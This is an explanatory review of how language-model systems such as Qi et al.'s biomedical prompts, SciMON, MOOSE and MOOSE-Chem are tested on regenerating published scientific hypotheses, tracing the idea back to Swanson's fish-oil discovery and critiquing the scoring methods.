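# Prompting language models to regenerate published scientific hypotheses: the main systems, their tests, and what the results show about machine creativity

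## What a rediscovery test is and where the idea came from

A rediscovery test measures how closely a language model can reproduce the central idea of a scientific paper it has not seen. The model gets the problem the paper addressed and writes a hypothesis, which a scorer compares with the published one.

In August 2024, chemists at Wuhan University published a method in *Nature* for adding deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to ring-shaped carbon compounds, using electricity, heavy water and an electrode of nitrogen-doped ruthenium (Wuhan University, 2024). In *MOOSE-Chem*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the same problem to a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The system proposed ruthenium particles in nitrogen-doped graphene, with heavy water as one of two deuterium sources. A chemist rated its match to the published method 3 out of 5.

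### The parts of a test

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A prompt is the model's input text, made up of instructions and any material the user adds. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user instructs the model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before its final answer, which often improves the answer.

In a rediscovery test, the prompt usually starts with the research background, which consists of the paper's research question, with or without a short survey of existing methods. Someone has to extract this background from the target paper (the paper whose hypothesis the model should regenerate) without revealing any of that hypothesis. Yang and colleagues told their annotators, for example, that if a paper's new idea is to replace barium chloride with barium sulfate, the survey may mention the chloride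 but not the sulfate. Extraction can also misstate the research question. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues present the Wuhan paper as an answer to the question of how to obtain deuterium gas more efficiently, but the Wuhan chemists wanted to make deuterium-labelled compounds, which are useful in drug development.

Tests also differ in which papers the model may consult. Some supply none, some a hand-picked set, and some a large collection that the system has to search. Retrieval-augmented generation is the standard way to automate the search. A program finds documents relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt before the model writes. Such programs often compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or passages. Words with similar meanings get similar lists. But Yang and colleagues point out that the idea needed to complete a new hypothesis tends to be in a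 paper that nobody has connected with the question, so a search for similar texts will tend to miss it.

The generator is the model together with its prompts. The scorer is either a human expert or an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the generated hypothesis with the published one. The score can be a yes or no, or a grade on a scale such as the 0 to 5 used for the deuterium case.

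Finally, the test has to keep the answer hidden from the model. The answer can leak through the prompt, for instance if the prompt includes a later paper that describes the finding. The target paper may also have been in the model's training data. To guard against this, researchers usually test on papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data is supposed to end.

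*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent test in which all of these parts are easy to see. It uses 643 papers from machine learning and five natural-science and medical fields. For each target paper, the model gets the titles and abstracts of the works in the reference list, under anonymous labels such as "ref-001", but no research question. Chen and colleagues kept only references dated before the target paper. The model writes five different hypotheses in one go. A judge model then compares each hypothesis with the target paper's title and abstract and returns "match" or "no match". A paper with one match out of five scores 20%. Chen and colleagues averaged these scores over the papers in a field and then over six judges, none of which was the model under test.

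Seven leading models, tested in July 2026, scored between 3.4% and 15.0%, depending on the model and the field. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average across the six fields, at 13.3%. These scores depend heavily on what the judges accept as a match, and Chen and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' decisions with those of human experts. They also had to estimate some knowledge cutoffs by counting back 116 days from a model's release.

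### One model or several

Single-model prompting means getting hypotheses from one language model, through one or more prompts, without retraining it. Researchers often split a task into roles, such as proposer, critic and ranker, and describe the result as a team of "agents". Such a system still counts as single-model prompting if the same model is used for every role. For example, Yang and colleagues call MOOSE-Chem a multi-agent framework, but their main experiments use GPT-4o for every role in generating and ranking the hypotheses.

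Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, give a reason to put such systems in the single-model class. They define an agent by its underlying model, its standing instructions and its tools, and observe that the agents in most multi-agent systems share a model and differ only in their instructions and tools. One model can then perform all the roles in turn within one long conversation. Xu and colleagues prove that its outputs follow the same probability distribution as those of separate agents if each step gets the same text, the tools behave predictably, the choice of the next step depends only on what is already in the conversation, and any randomness in picking words is shared. In their experiments on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, a single model did about as well as the multi-agent systems and cost less. None of those tasks involved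 proposing hypotheses, so the proof supports the classification here better than the scores do.

No single model can stand in for a system of several different models. Chen and colleagues tested such a system, using the four models that had scored best on their own, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Each model wrote five hypotheses per paper, reviewed the others' work and revised its own. A tournament then picked five winners from the twenty. The match rate rose to 36.0%, about 2.4 times that of the best single model under a similar panel of judges.

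Much of this gain may come from having more candidates to choose from. The share of papers with at least one matching hypothesis was 57.1%, only slightly above the 55.1% for the best single model in each field. The tournament mostly found extra matches for papers on which a single model already had one. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because using the judges' verdicts to pick the best of the four original hypotheses in each of the five slots would have reached only 30.8%, while the pipeline reached 35.6% on the same pooled papers. But the final hypotheses also averaged 114 words, against 56 for the originals, and a longer text has more chances to match something. Chen and colleagues have not yet run the obvious control, in which one model writes twenty hypotheses and the same procedure picks five.

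### Swanson and the fish oil hypothesis

Programs that recover known results are older than language models. BACON, from the late 1970s, recovered laws of physics from tables of data. The tests that use published papers draw more on the work of Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 Swanson, who was not a physician, proposed a medical hypothesis based only on his reading.

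Swanson's starting point was that scientists specialise, and specialists mostly read their own literature. One group may know that A affects B and another that B affects C, while nobody has put the two together. Swanson called the unnoticed link "undiscovered public knowledge". His first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold triggers attacks that cut off the blood flow to the fingers. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, retraces the route, and it goes roughly like this:

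1. Take a problem, C, and search its literature. For Raynaud's disease this turned up a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. Treat those findings as the linking terms, B, and search the literature on them, leaving out every title that mentions Raynaud's.
3. Look for something, A, that changes B in the helpful direction. Articles on dietary fish oil reported thinner blood and more flexible red cells.
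4. Check that the A and C literatures are strangers to each other: neither cites the other, and no third paper cites both.
5. State the implied link as a hypothesis. Fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

Step 5 is only a suggestion, because A can affect B and B can affect C without A having a useful effect on C. The effect may be too small, or something else may cancel it. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) say they aim to point to links worth investigating, not to prove them. By then they had seven examples, including a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine based on eleven B terms. In two of the seven, both about Alzheimer's disease, the link between A and C had already been published and only the connecting B terms were new. They had written software, ARROWSMITH, that listed the words common to two sets of article titles, excluding about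 5,000 uninformative words. A person still had to judge which of the shared words were meaningful.

Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested the fish oil hypothesis in a clinical trial, giving 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. Swanson welcomed their first report as support for the idea that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. In the fish oil group, the median time in the cold before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. But the full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), found a benefit only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, and not in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness. The evidence from this one small trial therefore supports only part of the hypothesis.

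Later researchers also used the example as a test case. They would give a program only the literature from before a known discovery, have it rank possible links, and check how high the real one came. *Literature-based discovery*, a critique of the field's methods, describes this as still the most common way of evaluating such programs. It is effectively a rediscovery test. The critique also identifies a bias in the method, because researchers repeatedly tested programs on the same handful of discoveries, mostly Swanson's own, which this style of search had already been shown to find.

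The correct answer could also rank low. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* revisited the Raynaud's case, fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared terms and 1,512th by a statistical measure of how strongly terms go together. For migraine, magnesium ranked 166th and 458th on the same measures. The paper also disputes that Swanson worked forward from the disease to an unknown A. If that is right, the five steps above make the discovery look more orderly than it was. A program that follows them will find fish oil along with more than a thousand other candidates, and the difficulty is choosing among them.

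### Predictions from old abstracts

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, tried something similar without any human choosing the linking terms. They collected about 3.3 million scientific abstracts from 1922 to 2018 and kept the 1.5 million about inorganic materials. They trained Word2vec on these abstracts. Word2vec is a small neural network that learns to predict which words occur near a given word. Training gives each word an embedding, here a list of 200 numbers. Two battery materials that both appear near words such as "cathode" and "electrochemical" get similar embeddings, even if no abstract mentions both materials.

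The program treats a chemical formula as a word, so the formula's embedding can be compared directly with that of an ordinary word like "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity. Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked materials by closeness to that word and excluded every material that had already appeared in an abstract with it or with a related term. The highest-ranked materials that remained were their predictions. The words that connect a material to "thermoelectric" resemble Swanson's B terms. For example, one compound ranked high because of its association with "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are all linked to known thermoelectrics.

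To check the predictions, they made 18 collections of abstracts, each containing only those published before a cutoff year between 2001 and 2018, and trained separate embeddings on each. They then took the top 50 predictions from each version and counted how many appeared in later abstracts alongside a thermoelectric keyword. On average, a top-50 material was eight times as likely to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years as a randomly chosen material that nobody had yet studied for that purpose. It was only three times as likely when compared with random materials that had a calculated band gap, an electronic property most thermoelectrics need. The second comparison is fairer because a chemist would start by ruling out clearly unsuitable materials.

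One of the top five predictions from before 2009, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, is among the best thermoelectrics now known. Researchers first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012. Two others appeared in the literature as promising eight or nine years after the prediction. By 2019, nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

This test measures whether scientists later studied a material, not whether the material performs well. Tshitoyan and colleagues partly addressed performance too. The ten best candidates with available physics calculations had an average computed power factor, one ingredient of thermoelectric performance, 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the embedding-based ranking agreed moderately well with the measured one. They also searched by hand for the first 150 predictions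 from the full collection and found that 48 had already been studied as thermoelectrics, in papers that the collection did not include. This supports the ranking, but it also means that an idea missing from a program's training text may already be well known elsewhere.

The date split only partly carries over to language models. Word2vec is small enough to train 18 times, but a large language model is far more expensive to train, so researchers generally use an existing model and look for target papers newer than its knowledge cutoff. Scoring is also harder, because it requires judging whether two paragraphs of chemistry express the same idea rather than counting how often a formula appears near a keyword.

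### Why use published findings at all

Testing a hypothesis in a laboratory or clinic is the direct way to find out whether it is right, but it takes time and money. The fish oil hypothesis went about two years before its first trial, which had 32 patients, and two of the thermoelectric predictions went most of a decade before anyone studied them, whereas a language model can write hundreds of hypotheses in an afternoon. Expert opinion is quicker than an experiment, but Yang and colleagues doubt that it is reliable enough in chemistry, because a slight change of topic can put a hypothesis beyond a chemist's competence, and even in their own field chemists may be unable to tell whether an untested idea will work.

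Researchers have already done the experiment behind a published finding, so the answer is available at once and is the same for every system under test. The scorer has to judge only whether a hypothesis resembles the published one, which is easier than judging whether it is true. However, a hypothesis gets no credit for being right in a way the target paper was not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothesis that scores 0 or 1 may still be good, and that only a laboratory experiment could show it.

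## The first systems: Qi et al., SciMON and MOOSE

Three research groups built hypothesis-writing systems on language models in 2023, a year before MOOSE-Chem. They used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now long out of date, so the scores are little evidence of what a current model can do. The designs have dated less, and MOOSE-Chem builds directly on one of them. None of the three groups had scorers decide whether a generated hypothesis expressed the same idea as the published one, so their work was more a forerunner of the rediscovery test than an example of it.

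### Qi et al.: biomedical papers split by date

In *Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could propose hypotheses it could not have read. They collected biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 and had GPT-3.5 condense them into pairs, each with a few sentences of background and a few hypotheses. Pairs from before January 2023 formed the "seen" set, with 2,500 for training and 200 for testing. The "unseen" test set had another 200 pairs, from papers published in August 2023. The researchers tried to use only models trained on older text, though they list the fine-tuning data of several models as "unknown".

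In a short prompt, Qi and colleagues told the model that it was a researcher, gave it the background and asked for new conjectures in a numbered list. The zero-shot prompt contained nothing else, while the few-shot prompt added five example pairs, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the background. They ran GPT-3.5, five general open models and two medical ones in this way. They also fine-tuned one model, WizardLM-13B, by training it further on the 2,500 pairs.

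Qi et al. scored the output in two ways. They used BLEU and ROUGE to measure how many words it shared with the published hypothesis. They also had ChatGPT rate it from 0 to 3 on each of novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability. ChatGPT was given the background and the generated hypothesis, but not the published one. A high average rating therefore means that the output looked reasonable to ChatGPT, but doesn't show whether the model regenerated the paper's idea.

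Llama-2-70b with five random examples had the highest average score from the judge, at 2.20, compared with 2.04 without examples. GPT-3.5's average rose only from 1.90 without examples to 1.96 with similar ones, but its novelty score fell from 1.42 to 1.02 and its verifiability score rose from 1.97 to 2.36. Qi and colleagues conclude that very large models do better zero-shot than with random examples, and they name two 70-billion-parameter models. On the unseen papers, both models did have higher BLEU and ROUGE scores zero-shot, but their averages from the judge were higher with random examples.

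Three evaluators with a biomedical background then rated ten combinations of model and prompt on the same four scales. Their average scores ranged from 1.77 for the fine-tuned model to 2.33 for Llama 2 with random examples, and correlated with ChatGPT's at 0.73 or higher. Qi and colleagues describe a sample of 100 test cases, but all 40 of the human scores they report for individual criteria are multiples of one-thirteenth, as they would be if each were the average of 13 whole-number ratings. If so, the correlations are based on very few cases.

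A more serious problem is that at least one background gives away part of the hypothesis. The background for a test paper on mechanical markers of heart attacks already states that two measurements can tell diseased tissue from healthy tissue at an early stage. GPT-3.5's proposal to use those two measurements as a marker for early detection is closer to a restatement than a new idea, though Qi and colleagues present it as the model arriving at the paper's idea from the background alone. The paper also hypothesized that the changes start in the cytoplasm and spread to whole cells and then to tissue, but none of the outputs Qi and colleagues print for this case includes that order.

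### Does more uncertainty help?

Qi and colleagues also tried splitting the work among four roles. An Analyst picks keywords, an Engineer searches the medical database PubMed, a Scientist writes the hypothesis, and a Critic comments on it and can send it back. They removed anything published after January 2023 from the search results to protect the unseen set.

Qi and colleagues found that using the roles without the search raised the judge's average score from 1.92 to 2.09. Using the search without the roles lowered it to about 1.5, and the novelty score fell from 1.23 to 0.78 or 0.57, depending on how they connected the search tool. With both, the average was 2.07. They explain these results in terms of uncertainty, arguing that discussion among roles widens the range of candidate hypotheses, while added knowledge can narrow it.

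*Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a measure of uncertainty, which the 2023 paper lacked. It uses Self-BLEU, the word overlap among a model's own hypotheses, and treats low overlap, or more varied output, as a sign of uncertainty. Across models and prompts, more varied output tended to be more novel and less verifiable. The follow-up therefore describes a trade-off, whereas the first paper had judged zero-shot prompting best. It also warns that extra knowledge may not help.

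Qi and colleagues did not vary uncertainty while holding everything else fixed, so their results do not show that uncertainty itself improves hypotheses. The four-role system also adds criticism and rewriting, either of which could explain its higher score. In the one full transcript they print, the system starts with the background that remote monitoring of heart implants improves patient outcomes. After six rounds, it produces the hypothesis that remote monitoring and wearable devices improve patient outcomes. The published paper had suggested that AI could pick out the alerts that matter and that smartwatches might replace some implants. ChatGPT gave the generated hypothesis 2 for novelty and 3 for everything else.

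The follow-up also rebuilt the dataset with GPT-4 and did not reproduce one odd result from 2023. In the original data, four of the six general-purpose models had a higher zero-shot BLEU score on unseen papers than on seen ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. On the new data, all six scored slightly higher on the seen papers. Qi and colleagues still repeat the original claim but acknowledge that someone should check the accuracy of the automatic extraction.

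### Why shared words say little about shared ideas

BLEU comes from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation. BLEU is roughly the share of short word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference text. The version of ROUGE most often used here is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. These measures are tolerable when a good answer has to look like the reference.

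Word overlap doesn't reliably show whether two hypotheses agree. "Fish oil relieves Raynaud's attacks" and "Fish oil worsens Raynaud's attacks" differ by one word but contradict each other. "Omega-3 supplements may keep blood flowing to cold fingers" shares no words with the first hypothesis but is close to it in meaning.

Copying the background also raises overlap scores, because a paper's background and hypothesis share much of their vocabulary. PMC-LLaMA, a medical model, had the highest zero-shot overlap in the 2023 study, with a BLEU of 22.4 on unseen papers against 15.5 for GPT-3.5. In the heart-attack case, it mostly repeated the background, including one sentence almost word for word. ChatGPT gave PMC-LLaMA an average score of 1.41, well below GPT-3.5's.

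Qi and colleagues compared the overlap scores with the human ratings. The correlation for BLEU ranged from −0.58 to 0.32 across the ten combinations of model and prompt. The fine-tuned model had the highest BLEU of the ten, 21.5, and the lowest human rating. The combination that evaluators rated highest had a BLEU of 9.4.

### SciMON: rewriting an idea until it differs from earlier papers

*SciMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different problem, the tendency of models to suggest things that already exist. It follows Swanson in mining the literature but aims to produce whole sentences instead of links between two terms. Its main dataset was 67,408 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The system was trained on and searched papers from before 2021, and was tested on papers from 2022. A classifier picked out the problem description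 in each abstract, and the remaining sentences supplied the idea the model should aim for.

The model got the problem description and a seed term that the new idea should be about. The seed term came from the target paper's idea. For a paper on translating speech as it arrives, the seed was "speech unit boundaries", and the paper's idea was a module that detects them. Wang and colleagues say the seed stands in for guidance from a human user, but it is still a large hint that makes the task easier than working from a research question alone. To offset this, they selected cases in which the background and the idea had little in common, then checked them by hand, which left 194 cases.

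SciMON could add inspirations to the prompt from three places:

- Semantic neighbours are key terms from the solutions to similar problems in the training papers.
- Knowledge-graph neighbours come from a network of about 197,000 tasks, methods, materials and measures, linked by "used for" relations that a program extracted from the papers. SciMON takes whatever is linked to the seed term.
- Citation neighbours are up to five titles from the target paper's own reference list, which a real user would have to supply.

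All of these are closely related to the problem. For example, one target paper was about making extra training data for a program that tags names in text, and its citation neighbours included an analysis of simple ways to do that.

After the model has written a first idea, the novelty loop begins:

1. Turn the idea into an embedding and find the 20 most similar ideas in the training papers.
2. Compare each one with the new idea, using a similarity score (the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings).
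3. If none reaches 0.6, stop.
4. Otherwise, show the model the ones that do, tell it that its idea resembles existing research, and ask for something significantly different.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new version.

In the speech example, the first idea was a model that finds the boundaries by predicting pauses. The second version combined acoustic and linguistic features. The third, called "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection", added attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. The rewrites became more elaborate but not noticeably closer to the target paper, which described a module that accumulates acoustic information step by step until it detects a boundary.

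Five annotators compared ideas from before and after the loop. With semantic neighbours, they judged 88.9% of the rewritten ideas substantially different from the originals, but only 55.6% of them more novel. A second round further increased the novelty of 57.8% of the remaining ideas. The new versions were longer, and the additions were often fashionable components such as graph models, sometimes several at once. An idea's similarity score can drop below 0.6 just because the model has added more parts. The search can also miss relevant work. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), which describes a later novelty checker, notes that simple retrieval often overlooks important aspects of an idea.

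Wang and colleagues also asked six language-processing experts to judge whether ideas were helpful, telling them not to expect breakthroughs. The experts rated 73% of the ideas from GPT-4 with few-shot examples as helpful, compared with 48% of those from T5, a smaller model that had been fine-tuned and given semantic neighbours. T5 nevertheless had the higher ROUGE score, at 0.258 against 0.151 for GPT-4. Adding knowledge-graph neighbours to GPT-4 lowered the share of helpful ideas to 66%. In a direct comparison, however, annotators found more technical detail in the version with neighbours 48% of the time, and most of the other pairs were ties.

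Some of the same experts then compared GPT-4's ideas with those in the real papers. In 85% of comparisons, they rated the paper's idea significantly higher in technical level and novelty. In the other 15%, the paper's idea was ambiguous or lacked context, so these weren't wins for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's ideas have "overall low technical depth and novelty" and that their methods only partly fix this. Results were better in a small biochemistry trial, where two experts preferred the generated sentence to the real one in 30% to 50% of cases, depending on the version. Wang and colleagues call that experiment preliminary.

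### MOOSE: background plus inspiration

*Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) covers social science. Its dataset has 50 papers from 2023, in fields such as marketing, management and psychology. The main model was GPT-3.5, with training data up to September 2021. Zonglin Yang, the lead author, later led the work on MOOSE-Chem.

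A social science PhD student divided each of the dataset's 50 papers into a background, one or more inspirations and a hypothesis. In one paper, the background is that people are starting to pay by facial recognition in shops. The inspiration is the herding effect, the tendency to copy what others do. Together they give the hypothesis that customers are more likely to pay this way if the customers ahead of them did. Getting from these two parts to the hypothesis is easy, but thinking of herding in the first place is harder. Across the dataset, the student likewise rated the reasoning as easy in 24 papers, but the association between background and inspiration as easy in only 12.

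The student then replaced the papers' own wording with similar passages from news sites, Wikipedia and business reviews. MOOSE gets only these web passages and has to find a background itself. *LLM4SR* (2025), a survey of language models in research, credits MOOSE with introducing this fully automatic mode and treats finding the research question as part of the system's job.

MOOSE works through a series of prompts. One finds a background in a passage, another chooses promising titles from the rest of the collection, and another extracts inspirations from the chosen texts. A final prompt combines everything into a hypothesis. Yang and colleagues added three kinds of feedback:

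- In present-feedback, separate prompts check the hypothesis for realism, novelty and clarity, and the model rewrites it, up to four times.
- In past-feedback, the system goes back after seeing the hypothesis and chooses different inspirations.
- In future-feedback, an early step passes its reasons along with its choice, and an extra step drafts suggestions before the model writes the hypothesis.

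Past-feedback did not work as intended with GPT-3.5. The model kept generating feedback that the inspirations were not relevant enough, so the next choices were closer to the background and the hypotheses became less novel. Yang and colleagues replaced this feedback with their own fixed statement that less related inspirations are likely to lead to more novel hypotheses.

The novelty check was also weak. It was supposed to compare the hypothesis with survey papers, but the keyword search seldom found a relevant passage. In a worked example about "blind boxes", toys sold in packaging that hides which one is inside, the search returned a paragraph about language models. The checker classed the paragraph as unrelated and rated the hypothesis novel.

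Three PhD students in marketing rated 400 hypotheses on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. One student rated all 400 and the others rated 104 each. In the baseline, GPT-3.5 writes a hypothesis directly from a passage. "Rewriting" means present-feedback.

| Method | Validity | Novelty | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 3.58 | 2.28 | 2.63 |
| MOOSE without past- or future-feedback, no rewriting | 3.34 | 2.38 | 2.50 |
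| The same, after four rounds of rewriting | 3.50 | 2.86 | 3.03 |
| Full MOOSE, no rewriting | 3.22 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
| Full MOOSE, after four rounds of rewriting | 3.75 | 3.20 | 3.37 |

Splitting the task into background and inspiration raised novelty by only a tenth of a point by itself, and it lowered the other two scores. Most of the improvement came from the feedback. The hypotheses also became much longer, with extra conditions and mediating factors, and the raters may have rewarded that.

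Yang and colleagues say that MOOSE can produce many novel and valid hypotheses, but its average scores are more modest than that suggests. On their scales, a 3 for novelty means that the main argument is not new and only one or two parts of it appear to be. A 3 for helpfulness means that a researcher would have to heavily change or rebuild the hypothesis. Some hypotheses scored higher, including one about personalised storytelling in crowdfunding campaigns that got 4.5 on all three scales.

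The MOOSE paper did not measure how close the system came to the 50 published hypotheses. MOOSE picks its own background, so it may not be working on the same problem, and the paper rejects BLEU and ROUGE for the same reason. GPT-4 rated the published hypotheses 3.38 for novelty. It gave full MOOSE 3.39 when the system ran on GPT-3.5 and 4.18 when it ran on the stronger Claude 3 Opus. It seems more likely that GPT-4 could not tell how new a hypothesis was than that MOOSE matched or beat top journals on novelty.

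Yang and colleagues later used all three systems as baselines for MOOSE-Chem.

### Should the retrieved papers resemble the problem?

SciMON mostly looks for inspirations near the problem, while MOOSE uses a hand-written rule to push the search away from it. The results from 2023 don't show which approach is better. In the biomedical study, examples similar to the background made hypotheses more verifiable and less novel, but those examples were meant to show the model what a hypothesis looks like, not to supply ideas for one.

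Yang and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They gave GPT-3.5 inspirations from different sources, turned off all feedback and had GPT-4 rate the hypotheses. One source was a keyword search using BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

| Source of inspirations | Validity | Novelty | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 3.77 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
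| Keyword search | 3.59 | 3.36 | 3.67 |
| Chosen by GPT-3.5 | 3.81 | 2.82 | 3.73 |
| True inspirations | 3.88 | 3.00 | 3.81 |

Random inspirations led to more novel hypotheses than the inspirations GPT-3.5 chose, and to hypotheses nearly as novel as those from the true inspirations. Distance from the background may help, or the judge may score odd combinations as novel whether or not they make sense. Keyword search had the highest novelty, but Yang and colleagues noticed that the inspirations it picked were not similar to the backgrounds, so the result isn't evidence that similarity helps. The backgrounds also differed between some of the rows.

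*From Overload to Insight* (2025) cites earlier research on people which found that the most helpful examples often come from a "sweet spot" between near and far fields. Models may respond differently. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), drawing on a distant domain made people's ideas more original but had no significant effect on the originality of the models' ideas, which were already more original on average. One possible reason is that models train on text from every field, so they may not share people's difficulty in making remote associations.

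Other recent results also suggest that distance alone isn't what matters. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (2026) compared sources of inspiration on 30 research problems. On novelty, material from other fields beat material from the same field 67% to 30%, with the rest tied, but it beat randomly chosen material only 47% of the time. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports that retrieval changed the range of ideas more than their average quality or novelty. Ideas generated from the same papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than those generated without papers, but using different sets of papers could broaden the overall range. No retrieval strategy was consistently best.

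"Near" and "far" may be the wrong scale, since Swanson's fish oil was far from Raynaud's disease by topic but close to it in mechanism. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) searches for this kind of match. It counts a paper from another field as a useful analogy only if at least two things in it play the same roles as things in the problem and are related in the same way. Testing such a search properly requires a record of what inspired researchers, which a reference list doesn't provide. The *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) team is asking researchers which earlier work inspired their papers and plans to release the answers as a benchmark.

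## How MOOSE-Chem builds a chemistry hypothesis

MOOSE wrote social science hypotheses by combining a background with inspirations. Zonglin Yang and new colleagues kept that approach in MOOSE-Chem and made three changes for chemistry. The system looks for inspirations one at a time so that each can build on the last, tries several ways of using each one, and ranks the results. The group also derived a formula for the whole process and had chemists build a benchmark to test the system.

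### One background and up to three inspirations

Yang and colleagues assume that most chemistry hypotheses combine a research background with a few pieces of outside knowledge. They write this as

h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ)

where h is the hypothesis, b is the background, i₁ to iₖ are the inspirations, and f is whatever reasoning puts them together. In chemistry, k is typically between one and three. An inspiration has to be something that nobody has connected with the background before, or at least not in the same way, because otherwise the hypothesis would not be new.

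The main illustration in MOOSE-Chem is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The background is logistic regression in several layers. Each logistic regression multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which becomes an input to the next layer. The research question is how to adjust all the weights automatically from data. The only inspiration (k = 1) is the chain rule from calculus, which gives the rate of change of nested functions by multiplying their separate rates. Applied backwards from the final error, layer by layer, the rule shows how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and a program can then adjust the weights accordingly.

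The evidence for the assumption is limited. Yang and colleagues cite long discussions with chemists, and cognitive science research that found creative ideas often join two seemingly unrelated pieces of knowledge. They don't report how many chemistry papers fit the pattern, but they claim it covers far more than Swanson's method because it doesn't require a chain of papers between the background and the inspiration.

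The definition is also very broad. An inspiration can come from the literature, a chance observation or a conversation with a colleague, so almost any hypothesis can be described as what people knew about the problem plus some inspirations. The program relies on a narrower assumption, that there are at most three inspirations and that each is in an existing paper. It has no way to find an odd, unpublished laboratory result, for example, though the definition would count that as an inspiration.

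### Deriving the formula

Yang and colleagues start with P(h | b), the probability of arriving at hypothesis h from background b. They break it into simpler probabilities, each corresponding to a task for a language model. The steps are easiest to follow for a hypothesis with two inspirations.

1. Finding the hypothesis includes finding its inspirations, so P(h | b) = P(h, i₁, i₂ | b). This relies on the assumption that h needs exactly these two inspirations. If a different pair of ideas could lead to the same hypothesis, the right-hand side would miss that route.
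2. Between the background and the finished hypothesis there is a first draft, h₁ = f(b, i₁). Call the finished version h₂. If its parts fully fix each draft, adding the drafts to the list changes nothing. But a chemist could also start with i₂ and write a different first draft, and the full probability is the sum over all the possible orders. Yang and colleagues assume a single fixed order, which gives P(h | b) = P(i₁, h₁, i₂, h₂ | b).
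3. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. So the expression equals P(i₁, h₁ | b) · P(i₂, h₂ | b, i₁, h₁). This step is exact.
4. Now drop i₁ from the second factor, leaving P(i₂, h₂ | b, h₁). This is an approximation, known as the Markov property. It treats the current draft as containing everything from the earlier steps that still matters.
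5. Split each factor again by the rule in step 3, into choosing an inspiration and writing a draft with it. The result is P(i₁ | b) · P(h₁ | b, i₁) · P(i₂ | b, h₁) · P(h₂ | b, i₂, h₁).

For any number of inspirations, the same steps give

P(h | b) ≈ ∏ P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, I) · P(hⱼ | b, iⱼ, hⱼ₋₁), for j = 1 to k,

where ∏ means "multiply together" and h₀ is an empty draft. The new symbol I stands for all the knowledge that could serve as an inspiration. In theory, including it changes nothing. In practice, Yang and colleagues replace it with a collection of up to 3,000 papers, and the program cannot choose anything outside that collection.

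Fixing the order is a bigger simplification in chemistry than in a field like mathematics. Yang and colleagues note that a theorem may need its supporting results in a nearly fixed sequence, whereas in chemistry the order usually matters little. Up to six orders of three inspirations can therefore lead to the same hypothesis, but the formula counts only one of them. In the 2025 conference version, they simply called the order "exchangeable". They added the explicit assumption about order, and the full sum over orders, in a later revision.

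The first assumption also implies something that Yang and colleagues don't believe. If the background and the inspirations fixed each draft, the probability of writing the right draft from them would always be 1, and only the choice of papers would be difficult. But they say that someone who knew layered logistic regression and had already thought of the chain rule might still need many attempts to invent backpropagation. Their derivation, which they call a proof, is more useful as a plan for a program. The program has a language model carry out each step and keeps the results that look best, without calculating any of these probabilities.

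The main benefit of splitting the task is a smaller search. With 3,000 papers and three inspirations, there are 27 billion possible sequences. Choosing one paper at a time means considering 9,000 papers, in three passes through the collection. Yang and Bing (2026), in *MOOSE-Star*, make the same argument for a literature of 10 million papers. This approach depends on recognising a good first inspiration before the others are found, which will be harder for some hypotheses. For instance, an idea about how to treat an electrode may look irrelevant if the draft doesn't include one yet.

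### Choosing the papers

The user supplies a research question, a collection of papers and, if one is available, a survey of existing methods. The program goes through the collection in groups of 15 papers. For each group, the model receives the question, the survey and the 15 titles and abstracts, then picks the three papers that could best serve as inspirations and gives its reasons. A collection of 300 papers makes 20 groups, so the first pass leaves 60 papers. A second pass leaves 12, and in the main tests the program builds its hypotheses from those.

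The model has to pick exactly three papers from each window of 15, even if none are useful or more than three are. It also doesn't see the papers' full text, so it can easily miss an inspiration that appears only in a methods section.

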